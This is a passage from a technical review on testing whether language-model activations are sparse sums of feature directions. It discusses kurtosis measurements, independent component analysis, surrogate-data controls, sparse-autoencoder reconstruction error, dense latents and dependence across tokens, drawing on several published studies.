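Milder differences in activation length also raise the kurtosis. If half the tokens have activation vectors 1.5 times as long as the other half, the excess kurtosis is 0.44 in every direction, more than five times what the 36,864 sparse features produce along a random direction. A high value along a single direction is therefore weak evidence for sparse features. Comparing directions is more informative, because a scale shared by the whole activation raises the kurtosis equally in every direction, while sparse features raise it most along particular ones.

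### Normalised tokens and surrogate data

Dividing each centred activation by its norm removes the effect of a scale factor shared by all its coordinates. If the centred activations are spherically symmetric, the excess kurtosis along any direction is then $-6/(d+2)$, or about $-0.003$ in 2,304 dimensions.

Centring has to come before normalising. Suppose that all tokens share an offset of length 5 and have a signal perpendicular to it, of length 1 on some tokens and 2 on others. Normalising before centring changes the signal lengths to 0.20 and 0.37, so the larger is still almost twice the smaller.

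Normalisation can also create heavy tails. If one direction holds most of the variance, tokens near zero along it have small norms, and dividing by a small norm magnifies their other coordinates. The real activations therefore need a comparison with surrogate data that have the same covariance and the same variation in length, but no preferred directions beyond those that the covariance implies:

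1. Centre and whiten the real activations.
2. Replace each whitened vector with a vector of the same length in a random direction.
3. Undo the whitening.
4. Normalise the tokens in both datasets, if at all, in the same way.
5. Measure the excess kurtosis of both datasets along the same directions.

Any kurtosis in the surrogate data comes from the covariance and the vector lengths, so only the difference between the real and surrogate kurtosis is evidence for sparse features. Eichhorn and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to photographs.

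A search for heavy-tailed directions can find some even in Gaussian noise. In whitened coordinates, a typical activation has length $\sqrt d$, so a token's projection onto the direction of its own activation is about $\sqrt d$. The fourth power of that projection adds about $d^2/n$ to the average over $n$ tokens. With 2,304 dimensions and a million tokens, this gives Gaussian data an excess kurtosis of about 5.3 along that direction, more than the 3.5 of a true feature. Measuring the kurtosis on tokens that the search did not use removes this effect.

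SAE latents pose a similar problem because their activation rule makes them heavy-tailed. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a Gaussian input that exceeds its threshold on 0.1% of tokens. Its output is zero on the rest and has an excess kurtosis of about 1,000, while the input's excess kurtosis is zero. Olshausen and Field's untrained dictionary showed a milder version of this effect. The fair measurement for an SAE is the kurtosis of the encoder's linear projection, $w_i\cdot x$, on new tokens.

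The encoder direction is also a better choice than the decoder direction. In the two-direction example from the first section, excess kurtosis is 7 along the first feature's encoder direction but only 4.3 along its decoder direction, because the projection onto the decoder direction also includes some of the second feature.

### Kurtosis across coordinates

A well-known result about heavy tails in residual streams concerns a different quantity, the kurtosis across the coordinates of a single token's activation. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) computed this kurtosis for many tokens and averaged the results. If features have random directions, the coordinates of any one activation should look like draws from a Gaussian. In a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream, the average kurtosis was far above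 the Gaussian value. After a random rotation, it matched that value almost exactly.

Such a result means that the coordinate axes are special, or "privileged", but it does not show that anything is sparse across tokens. Suppose 1,279 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the remaining one is always near 20. The excess kurtosis across coordinates is then about 71, even if every coordinate is Gaussian across tokens. Centring would remove this constant offset. Conversely, the 36,864 sparse features in random directions would look almost perfectly Gaussian by this measure.

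The privileged axes were unexpected because a transformer's layers read from and write to the residual stream through matrices that could absorb any rotation. Elhage and colleagues tested several explanations. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all rotations alike left the tails at least as heavy. To test whether limited numerical precision was responsible, they trained a model that applied a fixed random rotation when writing to the residual stream and reversed it when reading. This model performed as well as one without the rotation, and the heavy tails disappeared from the residual stream but remained in the coordinates that the layers used for computation. That left the Adam optimiser as the main candidate, because its updates depend on the choice of axes.

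In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested the optimiser's effect by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent. The excess kurtosis across coordinates rose above 100 with Adam. It stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent, which does not depend on the axes, although that model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the high kurtosis, at least in a small model. Coordinate axes can therefore look unusual for reasons unrelated to the concepts in the text.

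The architecture matters as well. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) analysed how excess kurtosis passes from one layer to the next. If a layer's output mixes $d$ independent coordinates with similar weights, its excess kurtosis is about $1/d$ of theirs, for the same reason that random projections of sparse features look Gaussian. A residual connection adds the old coordinate to the mixture:

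$$y_j=x_j+\sum_i W_{ij}\,\phi(x_i),$$

where $\phi$ is the layer's nonlinearity. The term $x_j$ keeps its own tails, so the excess kurtosis no longer shrinks by a factor of $d$.

Excess kurtosis can still shrink when a layer adds its update to $x_j$. If the update is nearly Gaussian, independent of $x_j$ and equal to it in variance, the sum has about a quarter of the excess kurtosis of $x_j$. So residual connections slow the loss of heavy tails, but something in training must produce those tails. In 24-layer models, Ji and colleagues found that excess kurtosis rose throughout training with AdamW, a variant of Adam. It rose less with KL Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales whole weight matrices, but remained high. A model without residual connections, trained with KL Shampoo from orthogonal starting weights, had an excess kurtosis of only 0.26 at layer 16.

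*Sliding Networks* (2026) reports kurtosis across the coordinates of individual vectors, and its results show the mixing effect within a single block. In the first block of a trained model, excess kurtosis was between 29 and 79 across the 3,072 values that enter the feedforward nonlinearity, but about $-0.1$ across the 768 coordinates of the residual stream after that block. Measuring only the residual stream's coordinates would miss the strongly non-Gaussian variables that help produce it.

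### Kurtosis across tokens

Simon and colleagues measured kurtosis across tokens because heavy tails affect their prediction of dead latents. Excess kurtosis was below about 0.3 in most of their model layers, but it was higher in parts of two protein models. It peaked at about 1.4 in the middle layers of ESM3 and was above 3 in the first two layers of ESM2-650M. They suggest the ESM2 values are high because those layers are close to the embedding, which is a lookup table with one vector per vocabulary item.

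Values below 0.3 are weak evidence about sparsity. More than ten equally strong active features would give such a value along a random direction, by the $3/L_0$ formula, and so would a Gaussian cloud with no features.

The protein layers are harder to explain by independent sparse features alone. Layer 29 of ESM3 has an excess kurtosis of 1.11. Such features would produce this value only if each token had fewer than three of equal strength, or about 16 with exponentially distributed strengths. Simon and colleagues also projected the layer's activations onto 5,000 random directions and recorded the largest value among 100,000 tokens for each direction. The median of these maxima was 8.0 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for Gaussian data.

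Heavy tails could also come from a scale shared by all of a token's coordinates, if that scale varies between tokens. ESM3's tokens have similar norms before centring, but a large mean can make the norms similar even when the centred activations vary in length. Variance concentrated in a few directions could also contribute, because a random projection then averages over fewer variables. Comparing the activations with surrogate data that has the same covariance and lengths would separate these causes from sparse features.

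### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) centres and whitens the data, then searches for the rotation that makes the new coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. It returns at most one direction per dimension, so it cannot recover a full overcomplete dictionary, but it can show whether heavy-tailed directions exist.

Early evidence came from word embeddings, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) found sparse axes that correspond to meanings such as "italian", "cars" and "film", and less clear patterns along the principal components. Each word appears only once in these data, but common words appear many times in a sample of activations, so the kurtosis of an embedding axis does not apply to running text.

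*Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) applies ICA to image tokens inside the language model of a vision-language system. Some of the 740 components respond to one kind of object, others to a colour or to a region of the picture. The evidence is the image regions with the highest scores, which show more about what the components mean than about how heavy their tails are.

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) report the most direct measurements on language models. They took a million residual-stream activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and divided each activation by its norm. Within each layer, they compared projections onto 32,768 random directions, the decoder directions of public SAEs, and the directions ICA projects onto to compute its components. Projections onto random directions were close to Gaussian in all three models. Projections onto SAE decoder directions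 had heavier tails, and those onto ICA directions had the heaviest.

Liu and Han randomly sampled 50 components per model from those on which the algorithm had converged, including a few from the embedding layers. An expert tried to label what each component responded to. The medians below come from their list of individual components.

| Model | Median excess kurtosis | Range | Labelled with high confidence |
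|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 24 | −1.1 to 298 | 44 of 50 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 17 | 0.2 to 234 | 43 of 50 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 22 | 0.5 to 268 | 40 of 50 |

These values are well above 3.5, the value for a true feature among 36,864 equally strong ones. If one on-off feature supplies a share $f$ of the variance along a direction and is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and the rest of the variance is Gaussian, the excess kurtosis is about $f^2/p$. A value of 17 could therefore come from a feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens and supplies 13% of the variance, or from one that is active on 1% and supplies 41%, and we can't distinguish these cases by kurtosis alone.

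Differences in token norm probably don't explain the heavy tails. Liu and Han normalised the activations before centring them, which could have left some differences in norm, but a scale shared by all directions would also have raised the kurtosis of the random directions. Scales that vary separately for different groups of directions could still contribute, as they may in photographs.

The kurtosis values alone leave open the possibility that the search found these directions by chance, because Liu and Han computed them on the same kind of sample that they used for fitting and did not repeat the analysis on surrogate data. Their algorithm, FastICA, did limit the influence of single tokens by using a measure of non-Gaussianity that grows more slowly than the fourth power. Tests on new sentences provide better evidence, because components that merely pointed at a few unusual tokens would not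 pass them. A GPT-2 component labelled "after" scored about $-22$ on that word in two test sentences, and close to zero when "when" or "through" replaced it. A second expert wrote tests of this kind for all 127 high-confidence labels and found 121 supported and six partly supported.

Components with heavier tails were also more often interpretable. Of the 150 components, 140 had an excess kurtosis above 1.2, and the expert labelled 126 of these with high confidence. The expert could label only one of the other ten with high confidence.

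But much of this kurtosis simply reflects which word is present. The 54 components that respond mainly to a token's identity have a median excess kurtosis of 45, compared with 13 for the 15 components that track a topic, genre or setting. Across all components, those with heavier tails tended to need less preceding text to become active, with rank correlations between $-0.41$ and $-0.50$. Each token comes from a vocabulary of at least 50,000, so a direction that detects a particular word is sparse whatever the model does with that word. The topic components are better evidence that a model's own computations produce sparse features, and their tails are still clearly heavier than Gaussian.

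On SAEBench's sparse probing test, a few ICA components detected labelled concepts about as well as a few latents from public SAEs, and consistently better than a few principal components. When ICA keeps all dimensions, its components span the same space as the principal components, so its advantage over them comes from the choice of directions. Liu and Han tested three models with at most about two billion parameters and did not report kurtosis along the principal components.

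The ICA directions overlap only partly with SAE dictionaries. In the audited samples, the median cosine similarity between a component and its nearest SAE decoder direction was 0.42 to 0.44, depending on the model. For comparison, the nearest of 32,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.15. Some components had no close match. For example, the nearest latent to a GPT-2 component for the word "water" had a similarity of 0.10 and was inactive on the token where the component scored highest.

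## Testing whether activations are sparse sums of directions

Heavy tails along a direction suggest that it is special. Sparse coding rests on the stronger assumption that a few directions from one dictionary are enough to rebuild each activation. SAEs often explain 80% or more of the variance with under a hundred active latents, but this alone does not establish the assumption, because a sparse code with a large dictionary also explains much of the variance of data that contain no features.

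### How well sparse codes fit data without structure

Take Gaussian data with equal variance in all $d$ dimensions, and a dictionary of $m$ random unit directions. A greedy code picks the direction best aligned with a data point, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what remains. The squared cosine between a point and a random direction averages $1/d$, and the largest of $m$ such values is roughly $2\ln m/d$. If each of $k$ steps removed that share of the remaining squared length, the code would explain

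$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\ln m}{d}\right)^k$$

of the variance. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, with 80 active, this is about 54%.

The estimate is too high because $2\ln m$ overstates the best alignment and the code uses up the best-aligned directions first. A counting argument gives an upper bound. There are about $e^{613}$ ways to choose 80 directions out of 65,536, and each choice spans an 80-dimensional subspace. The chance that a random point has at least half of its squared length in a given one of these subspaces is below $e^{-624}$, so for almost every point, even the best choice explains less than half of its squared length. This holds for both learned and random dictionaries. A much cruder code, which picks the 80 best-aligned random directions all at once and then fits their coefficients, explains about 29%.

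The table repeats these calculations for Gaussian data with equal variance in fewer dimensions, keeping 80 active directions out of 65,536.

| Dimensions with variance | Greedy formula | Ceiling for any dictionary | Random directions, chosen at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 54% | 50% | 29% |
| 1,152 | 79% | 75% | 45% |
| 576 | 96% | 95% | 65% |

The TopK SAEs that Sarawatula and Klindt trained without whitening explained 84% of the variance on average, with 80 or 160 active latents. This result is impressive compared with the first row of the table but unremarkable compared with the third. Real activations have uneven variance, so no row fits them exactly, and the right reference has to come from data with the same covariance as the activations.

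Massive activations distort explained variance even more. In an extreme case from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE on GPT-2 averaged only 0.05 active latents per token. It explained 95% of the total variance but none of the content variance, which excludes the part due to massive activations.

### A direct measure of sparsity

In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) ran the first direct test of sparsity in language models. They wanted a metric that would equal the number of active features if all active features had the same strength, and that would not change when the activations were rescaled. Counting the non-zero coefficients did not work well because sparse coding produces many small ones, so they proposed two alternatives.

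The average coefficient norm divides the average sum of a code's coefficients by the average of its largest coefficient:

$$S=\frac{\mathbb E\|z\|_1}{\mathbb E\|z\|_\infty}.$$

A code with three coefficients of 2 scores $6/2=3$. The normalised loss adds a charge for whatever the code fails to reconstruct:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\mathbb E\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\,\mathbb E\|z\|_1}{\lambda\,\mathbb E\|z\|_\infty}
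=S+\frac{\mathbb E\|x-Dz\|_2^2}{\lambda\,\mathbb E\|z\|_\infty}.$$

Neither equals the number of active directions when their strengths differ. A code with one coefficient of 10 and twenty of 1 also has $S=30/10=3$, although it uses 21 directions.

Deng and colleagues computed coefficients with an iterative algorithm instead of a trained encoder. For each activation, the algorithm picks the dictionary direction with the largest dot product, sets its coefficient to that product minus $\lambda/2$, and subtracts its contribution. It repeats these steps on the remainder until no new coefficient would be positive. The algorithm alternates between computing coefficients this way and updating the dictionary.

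Both measures were tested on synthetic data with 256 dimensions and 1,024 random feature directions. The strengths of active features were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the correct score was taken to be half the number of active features. Both measures followed this score up to about 20, then levelled off, so a score near the plateau can't distinguish moderately sparse data from dense data.

Both measures also separated sparse sums from three controls:

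- Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction.
- The same Gaussian directions with lengths drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which gives heavy tails without sparse features.
- Points whose coordinates are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random.

The simpler measures failed because the count of non-zero coefficients could not reliably separate the Cauchy control from sparse data, and the unnormalised loss could not separate the Gaussian control from sparse data. The Cauchy control is important because a kurtosis test along a single direction would give a misleading result on it.

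For real models, Deng and colleagues began with token embeddings from BERT, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and the small TinyStories models. In every model, the normalised loss was much lower than for the Gaussian control and within the range where it had been reliable on synthetic data. It rose with embedding size, but more slowly. The codes explained over 90% of the variance.

Deng and colleagues then measured every layer of four small BERT models on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with codes that explained at least 98% of the variance. All layers scored as sparse. The embedding layer was the sparsest, the middle layers were less sparse, and the last layers were sparser again. They suggest that the middle layers detect more high-level features and the last layers keep only those needed for the prediction.

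The Gaussian control is the weak point because it has equal variance in every direction, while embeddings do not. Suppose Gaussian data vary along only 5 of 256 dimensions. Ten latents, one for each end of each axis, reconstruct the data perfectly with five active at a time. The average coefficient norm is then about 2.5, which looks extremely sparse even though the data contain no sparse features. A low score can therefore come from concentrated variance, sparse features, or both.

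The later-layer results also cover only BERT, an encoder that reads text in both directions, whereas researchers usually train SAEs on decoder models. The synthetic tests used at most eight features per dimension. Deng and colleagues warn that the measures may fail when features far outnumber dimensions, because such data look nearly Gaussian, as the kurtosis calculations in the previous section also imply.

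### Evidence from decoder models

An earlier attempt compared a decoder's activations with synthetic data by how SAEs behaved on each. In Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge built synthetic activations with twice as many features as dimensions. SAEs recovered the features, and two signs indicated the right dictionary size: dead latents appeared once the dictionary grew too large, and dictionaries of different sizes agreed on their directions.

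Neither sign was clear in the feedforward activations of a small six-layer transformer. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned different directions. This could mean that the activations are not sparse sums, that they contain far more features than the dictionaries had latents, or that training stopped too early. Sharkey later thought that undertraining was likely, so the result is weak evidence about whether the activations are sparse sums.

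If every activation were the sum of exactly 50 features plus a little noise, reconstruction error would fall steeply up to 50 active latents and then flatten. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found no such bend when varying the L1 penalty, and describes this as some evidence against a single correct sparse basis. The GPT-2 results in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also show no bend. The unexplained share of content variance was 18.3% with 32 active latents, 14.9% with 64 and 11.3% with 128, a drop of about 3.5 percentage points per doubling.

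A smooth curve is only weak evidence against sparsity, though. If some tokens have 10 features and others 200, and the features differ in strength, the curves for individual tokens bend in different places, and averaging them hides the bends. A sharp bend would have been good evidence for a fixed number of features per token.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, included a control much closer to unstructured data. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the control, they replaced every token's embedding with fresh Gaussian noise, so that a word had a different vector each time it occurred, and passed the noise through the trained model.

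SAEs often explained far less variance in this control than in the real activations, so at least some of their success on real activations depends on structure that Gaussian inputs lack. But the control does not match the covariance or norms of the real activations, so the gap does not measure how much of the fit comes from sparsity. Later layers can also make Gaussian inputs less Gaussian.

In the same study, Heap and colleagues also randomised all the model's weights but kept real text as input. In many settings, SAEs reconstructed the resulting activations about as well as the trained model's. A network with random weights has learned no concepts, but it still gives each word a consistent vector, and text uses a limited vocabulary in which most words are rare. Heap and colleagues suggest that the random layers may preserve this sparse structure or create some of their own. A good sparse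 fit can therefore reflect the words in the text instead of features the model has learned.

The learned dictionaries may differ even where the fit is similar. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares SAEs that EleutherAI trained with the same recipe on SmolLM2-135M and on a randomly initialised copy. Its measure of unevenness in the dictionary's geometry stayed within 0.7% of its minimum at all ten layers of the random copy and was higher at all ten layers of the trained model. The comparison covers only one pair of models.

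### A design for a matched test

None of these comparisons matches both the covariance and the norms of real activations. The following design would do so:

1. Collect residual-stream activations, remove massive activations, subtract the mean, and keep some texts aside for testing.
2. Make a Gaussian dataset with the same covariance $C$, by multiplying standard Gaussian vectors by $C^{1/2}$.
3. Make another dataset that also has the same variation in length, using the surrogate procedure from the kurtosis test.
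4. Train the same SAE on all three datasets, with the same width, number of samples and choice of learning rates.
5. Compare the unexplained variance on unseen data at several values of L0.

With an L1 or JumpReLU penalty, one has to train at several penalty weights to find points with equal L0.

The surrogate procedure matches lengths in whitened coordinates because rescaling Gaussian vectors to the raw norms of real activations, though more direct, would change the covariance. A researcher can compare the raw norms of the surrogates and the real activations and, if they differ much, run both versions of the procedure.

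Suppose the SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained on real activations, 35% on the Gaussian data and 30% on the data with matched lengths. The difference between 35% and 30% comes from varying lengths. The remaining ten points come from structure beyond covariance and length. If all three figures were 20%, the fit would give no reason to believe in sparse features, however good it looked. (These numbers are invented to show how to read the result.)

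A gap in favour of the real activations would not prove that they are sparse sums of directions. Tight clusters would also produce a gap, because the SAE can use one latent for each cluster's centre, and the activations for a repeated word do form a cluster. Running the test on the same model with random weights would show how large a gap the words alone can produce. Limiting each word to a few occurrences would also reduce what the SAE gains from memorising common words.

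Finding that an SAE fits real activations no better than Gaussian data with the same covariance would also be ambiguous, because the activations may have too many sparse features for the SAE to find. Testing the SAE on synthetic data with the same covariance and known sparse features helps check for this. If the SAE fits the synthetic data no better than the Gaussian data, the test cannot detect that many features, and the result on real activations is little evidence against sparse features.

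### When the encoder misses the sparse code

Reconstruction error can also be large when the data are perfectly sparse but the encoder cannot find the right code. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an ordinary SAE encoder must fail on some codes if there are more features than dimensions, any two features can occur together in an activation, and the feature directions would allow a slower search to recover the code.

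The proof is short. Let $W$ be the encoder matrix and $D$ the true dictionary, and ignore the offsets. When feature $i$ alone is present with strength $s_i$, latent $i$ receives the input $(WD)_{ii}s_i$, so $(WD)_{ii}$ must be 1. When feature $j$ is also present, the input to latent $i$ becomes

$$s_i+(WD)_{ij}s_j,$$

which still has to equal $s_i$. So $(WD)_{ij}$ must be zero for every pair, and $WD$ must be the $m\times m$ identity matrix, which has rank $m$. But $WD$ passes through only $d$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $d$, which is less than $m$. O'Neill and colleagues prove this for ReLU. The same reasoning covers TopK and JumpReLU, because they also pass on the inputs of active latents unchanged.

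The theorem concerns the worst case and does not say how large the failure is. A calculation with random directions gives a sense of scale. Take 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, with 80 active at strength 1, and let the encoder use exactly the true directions. The other active features disturb each latent's input by a random amount with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{80/2304}\approx0.19.$$

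TopK would then select about 5 wrong latents out of 80, and the values of the rest would be off by about 19%. A search that adjusts all the coefficients together could remove this interference. Training can also find a better encoder than one that copies the true directions, so the example overstates the error of a good SAE on such data.

O'Neill and colleagues tested the effect on synthetic data with 16 features, 3 of them active, in 8 dimensions. They compared the SAE with an MLP encoder, which has an extra hidden layer, and with sparse coding, which searches for a code separately for each input. When each method had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding recovered the codes over 10% better than the SAE, measured by average correlation with the true values. The MLP encoder and sparse coding both recovered the dictionary about 10% better than the SAE. A weak encoder can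 therefore harm the directions an SAE learns as well as its codes. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, the MLP's advantage in predicting known codes was slightly greater.

They also trained all three methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, with 16,896 latents each.

| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 |
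| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 |

The MLP encoder had a 10% lower error with fewer active latents, so the ordinary encoder was missing sparser codes. Sparse coding used about half as many latents as the SAE but had a higher error, and its latent count depends on the cut-off for tiny coefficients, so the two are hard to compare. O'Neill and colleagues had also not optimised sparse coding for data of this size. The MLP encoder's latents scored better on an automated test of interpretability, with a median of 0.83 against about 0.6, which is evidence against the worry that stronger encoders find only unnatural features.

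Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. They kept the dictionaries of released Gemma Scope SAEs but replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a greedy search run on each activation. At layer 20, with the same number of active latents, this reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% of its value, so 20% unexplained would become a little over 19%.

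Judging by a greedy search, encoder failure therefore explains little of the error for those dictionaries. It might explain more of the error overall, because the dictionaries' directions were trained together with the weak encoder. Mencattini and colleagues treat the gap as a tradeoff for speed. Running the same search on the real and the surrogate data could measure how much the gap matters.

### The structure of what SAEs leave out

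Reconstruction error provides evidence about whether activations are sparse sums. Gao and colleagues found that the error falls as the dictionary grows but levels off above zero. They speculated that part of the activations has a denser structure, such as Gaussian noise. If so, adding latents would never eliminate the remaining error.

Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts the error $x-\hat x$ from the activation $x$. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. A feature missing from the dictionary tends to produce linear error, because its contribution stays in the error and a linear map can estimate its strength from $x$. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and discarded the first 200 tokens of each text, which SAEs reconstruct more easily.

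The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. The predicted error pointed in a substantially different direction from the activation, so it was not just the result of reconstructions being too short. The linear error shrank as SAE width increased. But in middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed at about the same share of the activations' variance across SAEs with similar L0 but very different widths. In other layers, it fell somewhat as width increased.

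Engels and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear error probably does not consist of features the SAE has yet to learn. They trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE. The new SAEs failed to explain 59% of the nonlinear error and 54% of the linear error, and the latents trained on the nonlinear error were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are consistent with their conclusion but small. Both parts of the error affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part is not noise that leaves the predictions unchanged.

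A limit on the number of active latents could produce the same pattern in perfectly sparse data. If a token has 100 features and the SAE can use only 60, it must leave out 40, whatever the size of its dictionary. Whether it leaves out a given feature depends on the strengths of all the others, so a linear map cannot predict the omissions well. The nonlinear error fell when L0 rose, which is consistent with this explanation. A constant nonlinear error at fixed L0 is therefore evidence that about 60 directions are too few for those activations, but it does not rule out a sparse sum of more directions.

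Engels and colleagues also tested whether a linear function of an activation can predict its squared norm. If features are nearly perpendicular and are either off or on at a fixed strength, the squared norm is the sum of the squared strengths of the active features, and a linear function can recover each term. The prediction was almost perfect for the activations, which they took as some evidence that activations are sums of features.

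But Gaussian data with an offset can pass this test too. If the data have unit variance in each of $d$ dimensions and a mean $\mu$, then

$$\|x\|^2=\|\mu\|^2+2\mu\cdot(x-\mu)+\|x-\mu\|^2.$$

The middle term is linear in $x$ and has variance $4\|\mu\|^2$, while the last term has variance $2d$. The linear term's share of the variance is therefore $4\gamma^2/(4\gamma^2+2)$, where $\gamma=\|\mu\|/\sqrt d$ is the ratio from the section on centring. This share is 67% at $\gamma=1$ and 95% at $\gamma=3$, even though the data contain no features. The test would be more informative if it used centred activations and compared the results with those from surrogate data with the same covariance.

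### Latents that fire on many tokens

Some latents in trained SAEs are active on a large share of tokens, which conflicts with the assumption that every feature is rare. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a dense latent as one that fires on more than 10% of tokens. The paper's counts imply about 105 dense latents in the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. These make up less than 1% of the dictionary but account for at least ten of the latents active on an average token.

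Dense latents could come from the training procedure or from the activations. To find out which, Sun and colleagues trained a new SAE on layer 25 activations after removing the subspace spanned by the original SAE's dense latents. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, dense latents appeared again. The result held at two dictionary sizes, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents. This is good evidence that the activations themselves vary along some directions on many tokens.

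Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder directions and nearly opposite decoder directions. A latent's value cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Each pair probably represents one continuous coordinate. Gao and colleagues had suggested that opposing latents in GPT-2 small arose because training had partly failed and one latent was cancelling spurious activity in the other. The removal experiment supports the view that the subspace exists in the activations, but it does not rule out some cancellation within a pair.

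Several kinds of dense latents have a plausible function:

- Position. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the two densest latents tracked how early or late a token came in the text, and were active on about 35% and 40% of tokens. Sun and colleagues found others in Gemma that track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph.
- Confidence. Some latents write to directions that hardly affect the choice of the next token directly. Removing one pair lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, meaning that the model became more certain. The effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the RMSNorm scaling fixed.
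- The next token's first letter. At layer 25, 21 dense latents raise or lower the scores of tokens that start with a particular letter.
- Parts of speech. In early layers, some latents separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".

Position and confidence apply to every token, so we have no reason to expect them to be sparse. An accurate description of the residual stream may therefore need a small dense part in addition to a sparse sum of directions.

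Another group of dense latents, in the middle layers, seems to change meaning from one text to another. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions and asked a second language model which latent's examples the new text resembled. For the pairs with the clearest effects, the second model rated the answer unclear in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. Such a direction may represent whichever topic is current, though Sun and colleagues cannot rule out a general meaning that is hard to describe.

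They explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The first principal component is not enough to account for the dense latents. One pair of opposing dense latents usually reconstructs most of that component, but few others lie mainly in the top five components. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that letting the first component bypass the SAE in GPT-2 lowered the unexplained content variance only from 14.9% to 14.4%.

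If activations have a dense part, Sun et al. and Engels et al. both suggest giving it a separate, low-dimensional channel so that the latents need to describe only the sparse remainder. The individual directions in that channel would be hard to interpret. Because dense latents are often active together, different sets of directions that span the same subspace can reconstruct it equally well, so an SAE may find the right subspace but learn directions that don't match any of the quantities the model represents there.

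## Testing whether features vary independently

The SAE loss treats the latents on one token as independent of one another, and each token as independent of every other token. Dense latents that fire together already violate the first assumption. Ordinary text is unlikely to satisfy either one, since a token about a spaniel is also about a dog, and a recipe stays about cooking for many tokens. The important question is whether this dependence changes the dictionary that an SAE learns.

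### Independence across tokens

Lubana and colleagues also point out that if the prior is a product over tokens, with the same factor at every position, the number of active latents should have the same distribution at position 5 as at position 500. Even with BatchTopK, which lets the number vary, there is no reason to expect more active latents later in a text.

Lubana and colleagues compared this prior with activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They scaled activations to unit length, took those at one position across many texts, and computed

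$$r_t=\frac{1}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\mathbb E[x_tx_t^\top]$ and sum to 1. They call $r_t$ an intrinsic dimension, but it is another version of effective rank. It rose steadily with position. When they shuffled the positions within each text, it stayed nearly constant, so the rise depends on token order.

A larger number of active features would produce such a rise, but so would a shrinking mean offset, because the calculation does not subtract the mean. Suppose the variance always fills 1,000 directions evenly. If the ratio $\gamma$ of offset to spread falls from 1 to 0.5, $r_t$ still rises from about 4 to about 24. Repeating the measurement on centred activations would separate the two causes.

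They also measured the cosine similarity between tokens 5 to 20 positions apart. For a stationary signal, one whose statistics are the same everywhere, this similarity would depend only on the distance between the tokens. In both models it also depended on the tokens' position in the text.

Lubana and colleagues projected activations onto the space spanned by earlier activations in the same text. With 500 preceding tokens, the projection captured up to 80% of the variance. Much of this variance would be captured even if the activations were independent. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, activations from 500 unrelated tokens would capture 22% if variance were equal in every direction, and about 43% if the variance of the $i$th component were proportional to $i^{-0.7}$, as in an earlier example. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline beside their curve, and only the excess over such a baseline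 is evidence of dependence.

The projection uses the current activation to choose the weights on earlier tokens, so the 80% does not measure how much of the variance could be predicted from those tokens alone. A trained module that reconstructed each activation using only earlier ones explained 29 to 40% of the variance, but it also used the current activation to select which earlier tokens to include.

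### How a small budget splits a curved surface

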